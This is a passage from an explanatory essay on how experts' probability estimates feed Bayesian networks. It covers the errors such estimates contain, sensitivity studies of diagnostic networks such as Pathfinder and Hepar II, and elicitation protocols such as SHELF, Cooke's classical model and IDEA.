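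The tables grow quickly. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four numbers, and one with ten needs 1,024. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, a paper on networks for defence problems, notes that experts have little time and rarely want to work through long lists. A common shortcut, called noisy-OR, needs only about one number per cause because it assumes that each cause acts independently of the others. According to the paper, causes seldom act independently in the networks it covers. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel, 2013) describes getting the numbers as a major obstacle and adds that experts may be reluctant to give any. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) report coming to the same view while building a model of cancer treatment.

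#### Why builders ask from cause to effect

The arrow could also run from "alarm" to "fault". The engineer would then have to estimate how often the alarm sounds (11.6%) and how often a unit is faulty when it does (15.5%) and when it doesn't (0.2%). These numbers describe the same factory, but the 15.5% is the probability that people get wrong.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s, argued in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* that people find P(H|E), the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, hard to judge but can often take P(E|H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, directly from experience. Suppose someone at the next gambling table calls out "twelve". We can easily work out the chance of a twelve with two dice (1 in 36) or on a roulette wheel (1 in 38). The probability that the person was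 rolling dice is much harder to judge.

Numbers that run from cause to effect are also easier to keep up to date. If a bad batch raises the share of faulty units from 2% to 10%, the engineer only has to change that number, because the alarm works as it did before. If her numbers ran from effect to cause, she would have to change all three, to 18%, 50% and 1.2%. This advantage is limited, since the likelihoods in the Leeds work also changed from one hospital to another.

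Pearl's example favours his argument because anyone can calculate the odds for dice, while a surgeon has no such calculation for how often appendicitis causes a particular kind of pain. Kaplan and Newman assumed that people can judge such probabilities, but said this needed much more testing. They also thought the estimates might only have to be consistent, not accurate. Consistency is enough when someone halves every likelihood, because the ratios stay the same, but not when someone consistently overestimates how well the evidence fits one favoured hypothesis.

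Reasoning from cause to effect has its own bias, because it feels easier than the reverse and can therefore lead people to overestimate the likelihood. In a 1980 chapter on causal reasoning, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. The two probabilities are the same if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, but most people who saw a difference chose the first.

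### The errors that remain

Asking people for each number separately prevents mistakes in combining the numbers, but the numbers themselves can still be wrong. The table shows how five such errors, with invented sizes, would change the program's answer about the alarm.

| Error | What the program receives | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% faulty; alarm for 90% of faulty and 10% of sound units | 16% |
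| Wrong prior | 10% faulty | 50% |
| Inverted conditional | Alarm for 16% of faulty units | 3% |
| Likelihoods judged by typicality | Alarm for 99% of faulty and 1% of sound units | 67% |
| Neglected alternative | Alarm for 3% of sound units | 38% |
| Evidence counted twice | The likelihood ratio of 9, applied twice | 62% |

#### Wrong priors

The evidence that people supply wrong numbers is strongest for priors. Ataç and colleagues interviewed family physicians, whose typical estimate of the probability of breast cancer before a mammogram was 50 times too high. Experts can also disagree. *Bayesian Decision Analysis*, a 2022 paper on veterinary medicine, describes a case in which outside clinicians supplied priors and likelihoods for one animal's possible illnesses. All of them thought at first that it had most likely swallowed a foreign object, but one put the chance at 30% and another at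 60%. One clinician's probability for a type of stomach infection was ten times another's.

Some of their likelihoods also differed markedly, and applying Bayes' rule to them produced three different diagnoses. One clinician's numbers gave a 59% chance of the stomach infection, another's a 92% chance of lymphoma and a third's a 93% chance of bacterial gastroenteritis. None gave more than a 7% chance of a foreign object, although every clinician had initially rated it the most likely cause. The group's composite estimate for a foreign object was 31%. An average of their final answers could not have exceeded 7%, so the result also depends on whether an analyst pools experts' numbers before or after the calculation.

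#### Inverted conditionals

The engineer is asked how often faulty units set off the alarm, but answers with how often an alarm means a fault. She might easily do this if she works in a repair shop that only receives units whose alarm has sounded, because she sees the second figure every day. There is plenty of evidence that people confuse the two probabilities when asked for P(H|E), as in the mammography problem, but the evidence that they also do so when asked for P(E|H) is less direct. Edwards's trainers had great difficulty stopping PIP students from thinking about how probable each war was instead of how probable the report was. The students learned the difference only after much explanation and practice, which a busy expert may not get.

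#### Likelihoods judged by typicality

*A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* recommends that doctors ask separately how representative a patient's symptoms are of a disease and how common that disease is in similar patients. This helps keep them from neglecting the base rate. But the degree of resemblance is still not a likelihood, because the typical symptoms of a disease may appear together in only a minority of the people who have it. Similarly, students thought frequent divorce more representative of Hollywood actresses than voting Democratic, even though it is less common among them.

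Someone who answers by typicality will usually make the evidence look too strong. The American practitioners who greatly overrated a positive stress test may have done this, although the survey didn't test why they were wrong. People also err in the other direction. The students in Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards's experiment gave likelihoods that made the evidence look too weak. An analyst therefore can't correct for typicality by shrinking every likelihood ratio by the same amount.

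#### Neglected alternatives

In the table, the engineer says that the alarm goes off for 3% of sound units because she has forgotten about power surges. Griffin and Tversky found that people hardly consider how badly evidence fits the rival hypothesis, which suggests that such mistakes are common. Asking separately for P(E | not H) at least makes the expert think about the alternative, but she may still miss some of what it includes.

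Edwards ran into this problem with his fifth hypothesis, "some other major conflict". The probability of a report under that hypothesis depends on which other conflicts are possible and how probable each one is. His team needed a long time to explain this to the students.

If a hypothesis is missing from the list, the program divides its probability among the others. The Leeds program covered only a limited set of diagnoses, so a clinician first had to decide whether a patient was suitable for it. People are poor at noticing such gaps. In a 1978 study of fault trees, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people lists of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people raised the probability of "all other problems" by much less than they should have, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

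#### Evidence counted twice

If a unit has two alarms connected to one sensor, the second alarm adds no new evidence. A program that multiplies likelihood ratios will nevertheless multiply the odds by 9 again and answer 62%. Rogers and colleagues cite an argument by Norusis and Jacquez that even slight dependence between symptoms substantially increases the number of wrong diagnoses when a program assumes independence. Edwards avoided this problem by having his writers produce largely unrelated reports, and he admitted that this may have favoured PIP. A Bayesian network can handle the two alarms correctly if its builder knows about the sensor and includes it as their common cause.

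An expert can also cause evidence to be counted twice by giving a prior that already reflects it. If an analyst asks the engineer in the repair shop for the base rate of faults, she may give the rate among the units she sees, which is 16% and already takes the alarm into account. When the program then multiplies by the likelihood ratio for the alarm, it will again give 62%. Doctors in teaching hospitals may make a similar mistake if they base their priors on patients who came to them because an earlier test was abnormal. None of the surveys of doctors tested this. An analyst can guard against it by stating exactly which population the prior describes and which facts about its members are not yet known.

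## How errors in the supplied numbers change a model's conclusions

If an expert's prior odds are 55 times too high, the posterior odds will also be 55 times too high, whatever the evidence. The Istanbul physicians typically made an error of about this size, giving a prior for breast cancer of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) instead of 0.2% (1 to 499). After a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10, a program that starts from 0.2% will calculate a probability of 2%, while one that starts from 10% will calculate 53%.

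The table follows both programs as more findings arrive, each independent of the others and each with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Findings | Answer from a prior of 0.2% | Answer from a prior of 10% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 2% | 53% | 51 |
| 2 | 17% | 92% | 75 |
| 3 | 67% | 99.1% | 32 |
| 4 | 95% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.99% | 0.5 |

The odds in the two columns always differ by a factor of 55, but the gap in percentage points first widens and then closes. The effect of a wrong prior becomes negligible only once the evidence is strong enough to bring both answers close to certainty. Until then, the second program gives the probability that would be correct if there were about 1.7 more findings.

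A single screening test is far too little evidence to outweigh a wrong prior. Even strong evidence corrects the answer for only one patient, because the program starts with the same wrong prior for the next.

Errors in the likelihoods don't fade like this, because each new finding can add another. If an expert sets every likelihood ratio at twice its true value, the odds after 16 findings will be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times too high. If she is equally likely to double or halve each one, her errors partly cancel, and the odds will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2⁴, or 16. Most experiments on Bayesian networks have used random errors like these, which do much less damage than errors in one direction.

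### How one number moves the answer

A large network contains hundreds or thousands of probabilities, and its builders need to know which ones deserve the most care. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, proved that the effect of changing any single parameter x has a simple form:

output probability = (c₁x + c₂) / (c₃x + c₄)

The constants depend on the other numbers in the network. The formula holds because the probability of any complete combination of values is a product of table entries. Each product contains x or 1 − x at most once, so any sum of these products is linear in x. The posterior is one such sum, P(hypothesis and evidence), divided by another, P(evidence). If x belongs to a variable with more than two values, the proof assumes that the variable's other probabilities keep the same ratios to one another when x changes.

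In the factory example, the alarm sounds for 90% of faulty units and 10% of sound ones. If x is the share of units that are faulty,

P(fault | alarm) = 0.9x / (0.8x + 0.1)

Raising the base rate of faults from 2% to 3% raises the model's answer from 16% to 22%, but raising it from 50% to 51% raises the answer only from 90.0% to 90.4%. A one-point error in the base rate therefore changes the answer far more when faults are rare.

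The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues use an invented medical network in which 80% of patients with raised blood calcium but no brain tumour fall into a coma. For a patient with raised calcium who is not in a coma, the network gives a 12.5% chance of a tumour. Changing the 80% to 65% lowers that chance to 7.5%, but changing it to 95% raises the chance to 36%.

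Sometimes a user only needs the most likely answer. In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, van der Gaag and Renooij (2001) proposed measuring how far a parameter can move before that answer changes, which they called its *admissible deviation*. In the factory, "no fault" is the more likely explanation of an alarm as long as fewer than 10% of units are faulty. If an engineer says 9% instead of 2%, the most likely answer will still be correct, but the calculated chance of a fault will be 47%, three times the correct figure.

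### A limit on the damage

Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, found a limit that applies to every network, so an analyst can use it without running any calculations on the network itself. For a parameter of a variable with two values,

|change in log-odds of the output| ≤ |change in log-odds of the parameter|

If an error multiplies a parameter's odds by 3, it can't multiply or divide the odds of any answer by more than 3. When the parameter is the prior of the hypothesis in question, the error multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by exactly 3, so an error of the same size in any other single number can't change that answer more.

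Chan and Darwiche illustrate this with a network about a building's fire alarm, in which the prior probability that someone has tampered with the alarm is 2%. Given a report that people are leaving the building, but no sign of smoke, the probability of tampering is 50%. Raising the prior by 1.6 points, to 3.6%, raises this probability by 15 points, to 65%. The limit also keeps the probability of a fire, which was 2.9%, between 1.6% and 5.3%. It falls to 2.1%.

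Log-odds also explain why experts need to be more careful with small probabilities. A change from 10% to 15% is more than twice as large in log-odds as a change from 40% to 45%. The model's answer, in turn, moves by fewer percentage points for a given change in log-odds when it is near 0% or 100%. An answer of 90% is sure to stay between 85% and 95% if the expert's odds for one parameter are wrong by a factor of no more than about 1.6. For an answer of 60% to be sure to stay between 55% and 65%, the limit is about 1.2. Small errors in a probability therefore matter most when that probability is near 0% or 100% and the answer is near 50%, as with a rare disease and an inconclusive test.

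The limit covers one wrong number at a time. If several are wrong, their limits add up in log-odds, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for a network with hundreds of doubtful numbers. Exact formulas don't solve this either. Van der Gaag and colleagues explain that researchers hardly ever vary more than two parameters together in a sensitivity analysis, because the results take too long to compute and are hard to interpret. The alternative is to change all the numbers at random, run the network, and repeat this many times.

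### Random errors in medical networks

In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (1990), Ng and Abramson tested how errors in the supplied probabilities affect Pathfinder, a network for diagnosing lymph node diseases. With its original numbers, Pathfinder ranked the correct disease first in 59 of 60 classic cases, or 98%. When they added random errors to its conditional probabilities, errors with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point lowered accuracy to 90%, and errors with a standard deviation of five points lowered it to 71%.

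They soon decided that this result was misleading. They had altered probabilities of 0 and 1, which stand for certainties rather than estimates, and half a point is a huge error for a probability of 0.1%. In a follow-up study a year later, Ng and Abramson left the zeros and ones alone and added the errors to the log-odds of the other probabilities. Accuracy was still 96% when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, and 90% when it was 0.25. But these errors were mild, since a log-odds error of 0.25 multiplies or divides the odds by less than 1.3. The follow-up shows that Pathfinder tolerated small errors, but it provides little evidence about large ones.

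Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested much larger errors on networks for liver and bile disease and found only modest harm. A companion paper by the same group, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues' *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996), describes the method. They took three networks, with two, three and four diseases, from a larger one, which they used to generate test cases. They then changed each probability p by the rule

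new log₁₀ odds = log₁₀[p / (1 − p)] + random error

The random error had a standard deviation, σ, of 1, 2 or 3. At σ = 1, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by 10, which turns a probability of 50% into 91% or 9%.

The researchers measured performance by the average probability that a network gave to the true state of each disease, present or absent. Errors in the probabilities that diseases cause findings reduced performance the most. Errors in the priors alone had a slight effect until σ reached 3, when performance fell sharply.

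Henrion and colleagues gave two main reasons for this robustness. One is that with plenty of evidence, the correct answers were often close to 0% or 100%, where errors make little difference. The other is that random errors tend to cancel in an average. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A system that always says 70% gives the truth an average probability of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

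(The paper's total of 0.56 is an addition error.) Another system assigns 100% to a random half of these patients and 40% to the rest. Its average estimate is still 70%, so it also scores 0.58.

This second reason is also the main objection to the study. The two systems have the same score, but the second rates half the patients as certainly ill and the other half as probably well. Exaggeration can even raise the score, because a system that gave every patient a 100% probability of illness would get 0.7. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that their measure was not a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an honest probability. They also warned that networks used for prediction rather than diagnosis might be more sensitive.

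Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argued that the average is a poor guide when the correct probability is close to 0 or 1, because the errors are lopsided. They recommended checking whether the most probable causes keep the same order. In preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing aircraft systems, they found that some were more sensitive to imprecise probabilities than researchers had believed.

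### Eight models and three kinds of error

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the 1996 experiment on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for diagnosing 11 liver diseases. The average probability of the true disease rose as they added more noise. They think this is because random errors tend to raise small priors, which made every disease more probable. For individual patients, the noise changed the ranking of the diseases.

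They therefore switched to a simpler measure, the share of real patients for whom the network ranks the correct diagnosis first. They applied it to Hepar II and to seven smaller networks they had built by computer from public medical datasets, covering subjects such as hepatitis, breast cancer and heart scans. For each patient, they estimated the network's probabilities from all the other patients' records, added errors to those probabilities, and computed the network's diagnosis. They treated the original numbers as correct, so the experiment measures how much the errors reduce accuracy.

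The study tested three kinds of error. Symmetric errors followed the 1996 rule, with σ between 0 and 2. Oniśko and Druzdzel imitated overconfident experts by lowering the smallest probability in each distribution and adding the difference to the largest. They imitated underconfident experts by lowering the largest probability and adding the difference to the smallest.

In all eight models, underconfident errors did the most harm, followed by symmetric errors and then overconfident errors. Errors of any kind had little effect when σ was below about 0.2, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by 1.6. The Istanbul doctors' error about breast cancer was far larger, at 1.7 on the same scale.

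The contrast between overconfidence and underconfidence is partly due to how the researchers defined them. Suppose that 80% of patients with a disease have a certain symptom. An overconfident error can raise this figure to 90% or 99%, but the symptom remains typical of the disease. At σ = 1, an underconfident error of one standard deviation lowers it to 29%, which makes the symptom unusual for these patients in the network. A cautious expert might say 60%, but she wouldn't say that most patients lack the symptom.

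Doctors who overestimate the probability of rare diseases are making underconfident errors, the kind that did the most harm in the experiment. The apparent safety of overconfident errors is therefore no reason to worry less about base rates. If a disease has a prior of 2%, an overconfident error lowers the prior further, while an underconfident error of one standard deviation at σ = 1 raises it to 17%. The experiment can't show how much of the harm from underconfident errors came from the priors, because the researchers changed all the probabilities together.

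In a separate test on Hepar II, Oniśko and Druzdzel added symmetric errors to one part of the network at a time. Errors in the probabilities for laboratory tests reduced accuracy most, but errors in the probabilities for diseases also reduced it. Some of the diseases in Hepar II depend on risk factors such as a history of viral hepatitis, so their probabilities are not all plain base rates.

### Rounding

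Experts tend to give round numbers, which is a different problem from giving wrong ones. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded all 2,139 probabilities in the Hepar II network to coarser and coarser scales. In one version they kept the zeros that rounding created, and in the other they replaced each of those zeros with a very small probability. The table shows the share of patients for whom the network ranked the right disease first.

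| Values allowed | Ordinary rounding | Zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1% | 60% | 60% |
| Every 10% | 30% | 58% |
| Every 20% | 22% | 58% |
| 0%, 50% and 100% | 10% | 52% |
| 0% and 100% | 16% | 48% |

The zeros caused almost all the harm. If a program stores a probability of zero for a symptom in a certain disease, it rules out that disease for every patient with the symptom, however well everything else fits. Without the zeros, rounding to the nearest 10% lowered accuracy by only one or two points. Even a network in which every probability was set to either "almost never" or "almost always" diagnosed nearly half of the patients correctly.

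An analyst can accept rough numbers for many of the entries in a network. Base rates of rare conditions are an exception, because an error that is small in percentage points can be large relative to the rate itself. A prior of 0.2% becomes zero when rounded to the nearest whole per cent, and no amount of evidence can then raise it.

### A right diagnosis with a wrong probability

Counting correct diagnoses avoids the problems of averaging, but it may not reveal a badly wrong prior. Suppose 10,000 women attend a screening clinic and 20 of them have breast cancer. The test is positive for 90% of the women with cancer and 9% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 10, so 18 women with cancer and about 898 without it test positive. The correct probability of cancer for each of these 916 women is about 2%.

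If the program is given a prior of 5%, the median estimate of the American practitioners, it will put the chance of cancer at 34% for each woman who tests positive. "No cancer" is still the more likely diagnosis, and it is right for 98% of these women, as it would be with the correct prior. An experimenter who counts correct diagnoses will therefore find no harm. But the program's probabilities imply 316 cancers among the 916 women who test positive, when there are 18. If the clinic offers a biopsy to everyone whose risk is above 10%, it will offer one to all 916 women instead of none.

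With a prior above 9.1%, the most likely diagnosis changes to "cancer", and the share of correct diagnoses among these women drops from 98% to 2%. The share stays at 98% until the prior crosses that threshold, even though the model's probabilities get steadily worse as the error in the prior grows.

A model can also classify many cases correctly without having learned anything from the evidence. Onísko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure*, removed every link from a network that sorts recordings of fetal heartbeats into three classes. The network could then only predict the most common class, but it was still right for the 78% of cases that belonged to that class.

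Some uses of a model don't require correct probabilities. When there are only two hypotheses, a wrong prior multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk. A clinic with room for 50 urgent appointments could give them to the same 50 women whether the prior was 0.2% or 10%. If the clinic later learns how many of its patients had cancer, it can estimate the factor and divide every patient's odds by it to correct the probabilities.

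Errors in the supplied probabilities can change how a model ranks several diseases for one patient. If an expert overestimates every disease's probability by the same factor, the order stays the same. But an expert who neglects base rates will overestimate rare diseases relative to common ones, so a rare disease may move above a common one that fits the symptoms slightly less well.

### Networks without base rates

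Henrion and colleagues suggested in 1996 testing networks with the systematic biases that psychologists had found in people, as well as with random errors. Oniśko and Druzdzel partly followed this suggestion by testing overconfident and underconfident errors. But none of these experiments gave a network the priors that doctors supply, or raised only the priors of rare diseases by realistic amounts. The closest tests made all the priors equal, as complete base-rate neglect would.

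When Ng and Abramson replaced Pathfinder's priors with equal ones, the number of correct diagnoses fell from 59 to 53 out of 60. The average score on a proper scoring rule, where 1 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible, fell from 0.88 to 0.84. Both losses are moderate, but they might be larger in ordinary cases, because the test used classic cases, in which the evidence was probably clearer than usual. But Pathfinder's builders had adjusted some of its conditional probabilities after it misdiagnosed test cases. The numbers may therefore have suited the expert's priors unusually well, which would exaggerate the loss.

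Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, also compared true base rates with equal priors, using a system that questions patients in ordinary language and applies Bayes' rule to choose among 49 diseases. In 50 simulated cases, it made 35 correct diagnoses with each set of priors. The researchers attribute the equal results to a rule that the system must ask at least 12 questions before it decides, which lets it gather enough evidence to outweigh the prior.

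Although the totals were equal, the system with equal priors correctly diagnosed more patients with rare diseases (10 of 13, up from 8) and fewer with moderately common ones (11 of 17, down from 13). Differences of two patients could easily be chance, but this is the pattern one would expect from equal priors. Few real patients have rare diseases, so a gain in accuracy on those diseases improves overall accuracy less than an equal gain on common ones.

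Base rates that took the patient's age and sex into account produced 37 correct diagnoses, again only two more. Kesmen and colleagues expect the choice of prior to matter more in systems that cover more diseases with overlapping symptoms, where a limited number of questions may not be enough to tell the diseases apart.

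## Procedures for drawing better probabilities from people

Statisticians who need a prior from an expert usually follow an elicitation protocol, a fixed series of questions and discussions meant to prevent known errors of judgement. Most protocols take their list of errors from the research that Tversky and Kahneman began. Kynn (2008), in *The ‘heuristics and biases’ bias in expert elicitation*, argued that statisticians relied too heavily on this research. Statisticians cited the papers of the 1970s as the definitive account of how people judge probabilities. But psychologists had debated those papers at the time, and in Kynn's view later work had "largely refuted many of the claims". Statisticians also almost completely ignored more than a decade of research on counts and on the wording of questions.

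Kynn recommended training experts first, wording questions carefully, asking for frequencies instead of probabilities, and breaking hard judgements into parts. *Elicitation by design in ecology* (Low Choy, O'Leary and Mengersen, 2009) also adopts her advice to ask experts for their reasons, especially when they give a very high or very low probability. According to *Biases in Bias Elicitation* (Manzi and Forster, 2018), she wanted analysts to check each expert's answers for consistency and, if possible, to repeat the questions later.

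Nobody seems to have published a formal reply to the article, but later authors drew different lessons from it. Low Choy and colleagues built several of its recommendations into their own procedure. The review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) mentions the controversy briefly and otherwise follows the conventional account. Kuhnert, Hayes and colleagues (2009), in *Expert opinion in statistical models*, call experts' limitations "well documented, but still debated", and cite Kynn for the view that overconfidence is arguably the most dangerous of them.

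Kynn was right that wording matters, as the reversed birth-order question shows, but "largely refuted" is too strong a claim about base-rate neglect. Natural frequencies raise the average success rate only from 4% to 24%, so most people still get the answer wrong.

Statisticians took little about base-rate neglect from the 1970s papers. *Review of SEE guidelines* compares 16 sets of guidance on structured expert elicitation. Ten discuss *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number already in mind, and nine discuss overconfidence. Four discuss representativeness, and none lists base-rate neglect.

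### The Sheffield framework

In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), a trained facilitator works with a small group of experts for about a day. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan, one of its developers, explains it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) using a workshop he ran for a British government project in 2014. Five experts helped predict how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035.

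| Step | What the experts do | Main error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence dossier | Read and add to a summary of the evidence, which stays in front of them | Relying on whatever comes to mind most easily |
| Training and definition | Practise on another question and agree exactly what the quantity means | Misunderstanding |
| Plausible range | Privately write down the lowest and highest believable values | Overconfidence |
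| Median and quartiles | Privately divide the range into four equally probable parts | Anchoring |
| Discussion | See everyone's answers and explain the differences | Missing knowledge, domination by one person |
| Group judgement | Agree what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to them | False consensus |

O'Hagan starts with the range because people usually make their ranges too narrow. In some studies, ranges that people were 95% sure of contained the true value only about 65% of the time. The facilitator therefore asks each expert to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside her range. If she could believe this, she should widen the range.

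People distinguish poorly between degrees of near-certainty. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. SHELF therefore asks experts for a range only to make them think about extremes, and bases the probability distribution on their median and quartiles.

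The experts supply these numbers themselves, because a number from the facilitator could become an anchor. In another of O'Hagan's exercises, two groups of about 90 people each judged the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 8 million. The group asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions.

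Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, cite two experiments in which people were less overconfident when the analyst named the values and asked for probabilities. Avoiding anchors by not naming values may therefore leave people more overconfident. SHELF's facilitator may name values only at the group stage, when the experts have already heard many numbers.

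None of these steps deals specifically with base rates. The dossier can include them, but an expert may read a base rate and still give it too little weight, as people did when they judged Jack's occupation. In O'Hagan's workshop, the best protection came from the choice of question. The project needed

conditions in 2035 = rate per person in 2012 × (1 + change in rate) × population in 2035

and it already had good data on the 2012 rate and a forecast of the population. The experts only had to judge the change. They couldn't neglect or misremember the existing rate, because the calculation supplied it. An analyst can do the same whenever records cover the base rate but not the change that the model needs.

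### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model measures how good each expert's judgement is and weights her answers accordingly. Each expert answers test questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, as well as the real questions. For every quantity, she gives a low value, a median and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

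The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least as much through bad luck:

score = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in band i, pᵢ is the share that should be there, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, with narrower ranges scoring higher, and can give zero weight to experts who score very low.

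Suppose experts answer ten test questions, and each expert's errors are evenly split between too high and too low. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true answers scores 0.55. A second expert, whose ranges miss four, scores 0.10, and a third, whose ranges miss six, scores 0.002. If their ranges are equally informative, the first expert gets more than five times the weight of the second, and the third gets almost none.

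Weighting experts by their scores on test questions targets overconfidence. It can also expose wrong base rates if the questions cover them. A doctor whose ranges for the prevalence of ten rare diseases all lie above the true figures will score practically zero. But weighting can't correct an error that all the experts share. If every estimate of a disease's prevalence lies between 5% and 10%, so will every weighted average of them, even if the true figure is 0.2%.

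O'Hagan cites two analyses in which weighting people by performance worked better than weighting them equally. Because the answers to the real questions seldom become known, both analyses used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. They therefore show that skill carries over from one test question to another, but not that it carries over to the real questions.

### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

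The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") gives experts two chances to answer. Burgman's *Risk and expert judgment* describes a closely related procedure. The experts agree on what the question means, and then each privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and a degree of confidence. They compare and discuss their answers, and then each privately gives a final estimate. In IDEA, the analyst then usually averages the final estimates.

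Agreeing on what a question means keeps experts from answering different questions, and having them answer privately limits the influence of a senior or forceful colleague. Asking for the extremes before the best estimate is meant to reduce overconfidence and anchoring, but the order may not matter much. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, ran three experiments in which 550 people gave their best estimate either before or after constructing a range. The order made no significant difference to accuracy in eight of nine tests.

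Burgman names base-rate neglect among the failings of individual experts and advises asking them to anticipate problems with base rates, but gives no specific step for doing so. The IDEA guidance recommends giving experts background information between the two rounds of estimates, and this could include a base rate. Waiting until then keeps the first estimates independent of the base rate. However, each expert must then revise a number she has already given, and anchoring is a reason to expect that she won't revise it enough.

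O'Hagan thinks no one can say which protocol is the most accurate. A proper comparison would randomly assign many genuine experts to protocols and ask them about quantities in their own fields whose true values later became known. Bojke, Soares and Claxton (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Healthcare Decision Making*, found little empirical evidence for almost all the choices an analyst has to make.

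Full protocols also take too long to use for every number in a large model. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance suggests starting with a quick best estimate and likely range for each number, then running the model at both ends of each range. Only the numbers whose ranges change the result most get a full elicitation. This check can also fail if an overconfident expert gives too narrow a range. If a doctor puts the prior for breast cancer at 10%, with a likely range of 7% to 13%, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a probability between 43% and 60%, whereas the true prior of 0.2% would give 2%.

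### Errors that are easy or hard to correct

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt classify base-rate neglect as easy to correct because they think some errors come from using a poor method, and people readily accept a better one. For example, few people still insist that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller once someone explains the logic. The remedy for base-rate neglect is to ask for the base rate and the likelihoods separately. They also classify conservatism, insensitivity to sample size and predictions that regress too little toward the mean as easy to correct.

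They list overconfidence and anchoring as hard to correct, because explanation and training don't reliably remove them. They also list *availability*, the habit of judging something probable because examples come easily to mind, and all errors that come from what an expert wants or fears.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list the remedy for base-rate neglect without testing it, and spend the rest of the article on errors that are hard to correct. As the factory example showed, the remedy works for someone who knows the base rate but leaves it out. It can't help the family physicians in Istanbul, whose typical prior for breast cancer was 50 times too high. If vivid memories or the fear of missing a cancer inflated their figures, those errors are among the ones that are hard to correct. Asking separate questions corrects base-rate neglect but leaves any such errors in the base rate itself.

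To counter availability bias, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend giving the expert statistics. When the missing number is itself a base rate, the analyst has to look it up and may then not need to ask the expert. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) argues more generally that analysts should turn to expert judgement only where the best available research leaves too much unknown.

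Hypothetical bets can reveal whether fear has influenced a probability estimate. Suppose a doctor says that 5% of women at a screening clinic have breast cancer. She should be equally happy to win a prize if a randomly chosen woman there has cancer or to win the same prize if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 5 of which are red. If she would much rather draw from the bag, she believes the true figure is below 5%.

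Asking people for their reasons can also uncover unstated assumptions, which Low Choy and colleagues warn often lie behind extreme probabilities. If the engineer in the repair shop had to explain her fault rate, her reasons would show that she was thinking only of units whose alarm had sounded. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) cautions, however, that such errors can survive any of the elicitation methods it reviews.

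### Asking for counts

Three of the 16 guidelines recommend asking for frequencies, and two of those advise against asking for probabilities. The best evidence for frequencies comes from problems such as the mammography one, in which the experimenter supplies the numbers and people only have to combine them. Experts don't need that skill when a program combines the numbers for them.

Those experiments don't show whether experts give more accurate base rates when asked for counts. Counts have at least one practical advantage with rare events. A doctor who thinks in whole percentages can't express 0.2%, but she can say "20 women in 10,000". She still has to know the correct count.

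### Starting from a comparison class

When there is no published base rate, an analyst can ask the expert to name a class of similar cases and estimate its base rate before she considers the details of the case. For example, she may have to forecast whether a government will fall within a year. If 10 of 100 comparable governments did, she starts at 10%. If the governing coalition has just split, and such splits are three times as common before a fall as otherwise, the odds triple from 1:9 to 1:3, which is a probability of 25%.

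This order makes some use of anchoring. People who start from a vivid impression of the case and adjust too little will neglect the base rate, while people who start from the base rate and adjust too little will neglect the evidence. Neglecting the evidence does much less harm when the evidence is weak, but it can be the worse mistake when the evidence is strong.

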